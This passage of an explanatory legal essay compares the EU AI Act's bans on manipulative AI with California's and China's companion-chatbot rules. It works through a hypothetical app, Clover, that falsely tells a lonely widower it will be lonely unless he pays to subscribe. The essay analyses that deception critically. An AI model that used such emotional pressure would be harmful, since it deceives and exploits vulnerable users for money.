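National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. Violating Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives maximum fines of €15 million or 3% for violating Article 50.

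By early October 2026, no authority appears to have announced a penalty under either ban or under Article 50. The lack of penalties is unsurprising for Article 50, which had applied for only two months, but the bans had applied for twenty. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, though under privacy law.

### The Act beside Principle 4

| | Principle 4 | AI Act |
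|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody in law, though it addresses people who design, sell and use robots | Companies, public bodies and others that provide AI systems or use them professionally |
| Is intent needed? | Unclear, because "to exploit" may mean an aim or an effect | No, an effect on behaviour is enough |
| Who counts as vulnerable? | Not defined | Under Article 5(1)(b), people vulnerable through age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
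| What harm is required? | Exploitation, with no minimum | For Article 5, significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely; for Article 50, none |
| What must people learn? | That the robot is a machine, and perhaps what it is for | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the commander's planner is subject only to the law of war and his own country's rules. Principle 4 leaves readers to decide whether it covers such systems.

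### A companion app that says it will be lonely

Imagine that a Dutch company advertises an app called Clover to people over 70. The app is free for a month. On the last day, it tells Wim, a 79-year-old widower, that it will be lonely unless he subscribes for €20 a month, and he does.

Clover's claim is false or at least misleading, so the company probably uses a deceptive technique. The Commission thinks a technique can be deceptive or manipulative even when people are aware of it, if they cannot resist it, so the company's defence would be weak if it argued that Wim knew from the first screen that Clover was AI.

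It is harder to show that the plea distorted Wim's behaviour in particular, since he might have subscribed anyway. The company's records could show whether it affected customers as a group. If 8% subscribe after a neutral reminder and 14% after the plea, the plea has changed the decision of about six people in every hundred. Many companies run such comparisons to choose their wording, and an authority could ask for the results.

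The same records would help the authority decide which ban applies. The company chose older customers, which suggests that it exploited their age. But it could reply that it exploited loneliness, which is not on the list. If the plea worked just as well on 30-year-old users, that reply would be somewhat persuasive, and the authority would do better to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. Wim loses €240 a year, which may not be significant unless he is poor. If the company had 50,000 customers like him, it would take €12 million a year, and the Commission's assessment considers the number of people affected. But the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant, so an authority cannot reach the threshold just by adding up small losses.

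The authority could argue instead that Clover made Wim dependent. Perhaps he stops going to his card club and becomes distressed whenever the app is down. But he was recently widowed, and he may have withdrawn from his friends before he started using the app. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare users who received the plea with similar users who did not, probably over months. The Commission recommends caution in favour of older people when the evidence is uncertain, which makes the authority's task easier, but it would still have to show that serious harm is likely.

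Consumer law offers a better chance, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which long predates the AI Act, prohibits misleading and aggressive selling even when the harm is not significant. The directive always treats it as unfair for a trader to tell a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer does not buy, which is similar to Clover's plea. Clover mentions its own feelings, not anyone's livelihood, so an authority would have to use the directive's general rules, but Wim's €240 would be enough to start a case.

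Article 50 would not help him. Clover can tell him once that it is AI and go on pleading for years.

### California and China

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and they must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Most of the law's other protections are for minors. Clover's plea would probably be lawful in California as long as Clover identified itself as AI. The California law offers a stronger remedy than the AI Act because people injured by a violation can sue the operator themselves, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Under the AI Act, Wim can complain to an authority but depends on it to act.

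China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited providers from setting emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from obstructing users who want to leave a companion service. It also told providers to help older users name an emergency contact. None of these provisions required proof of significant harm, so Clover's plea would have been much easier to prohibit. But such broad terms give officials wide discretion, and companies may withdraw harmless products to be safe. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom humanlike agents as the date for the rules approached.

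### Whether the threshold is too high and the terms too vague

Clover illustrates the most common criticism of Article 5, that it misses deceptions whose harm is small each time or builds up slowly. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection to the Commission's first draft in 2021, pointing out that harm can accumulate without any one event crossing a threshold of seriousness. The final text added financial harm but kept a threshold.

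The Commission replies that Article 5 should have a narrow scope because it bans products outright and carries the Act's highest fines. It also replies that other laws, including those on consumer protection, data protection and online platforms, still apply to lesser deceptions. The second reply works well for Wim, who bought something, but less well where a public body or an employer runs the chatbot, because consumer law protects people only in their dealings with traders.

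Critics also complain that the terms are too vague, much as Collins complained about Principle 4. The Act leaves "deceptive techniques", "vulnerabilities" and "significant harm" undefined. "Material distortion" comes from consumer law, where courts have interpreted similar words for years. But for "significant harm" the Commission cites two judgments about damage to protected nature sites, one from cockle fishing and the other from a road. These offer little guidance on when a widower's loneliness would count as significant harm.

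The Act's flexibility makes it hard for a company to know whether its app is lawful. The guidelines' two companion apps differ in their effects, so even a careful company cannot tell from the design alone which one it has built. It would have to test the app on real users and watch for dependence, and Article 5 does not expressly require either. A defender of the Act can answer that a precise list of forbidden tricks would be out of date within a year, and that companies would design around it. If the law had banned only claims of need, for example, an app could have switched to promising "one more thing" to say.

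Lowering the harm threshold only in Article 5(1)(b) would answer much of the first criticism. A high threshold is easiest to justify in a rule that protects everybody, because almost any sales technique harms someone slightly. It is harder to justify where a company has deliberately chosen customers who are less able to resist, and where smaller harms could bring smaller fines.
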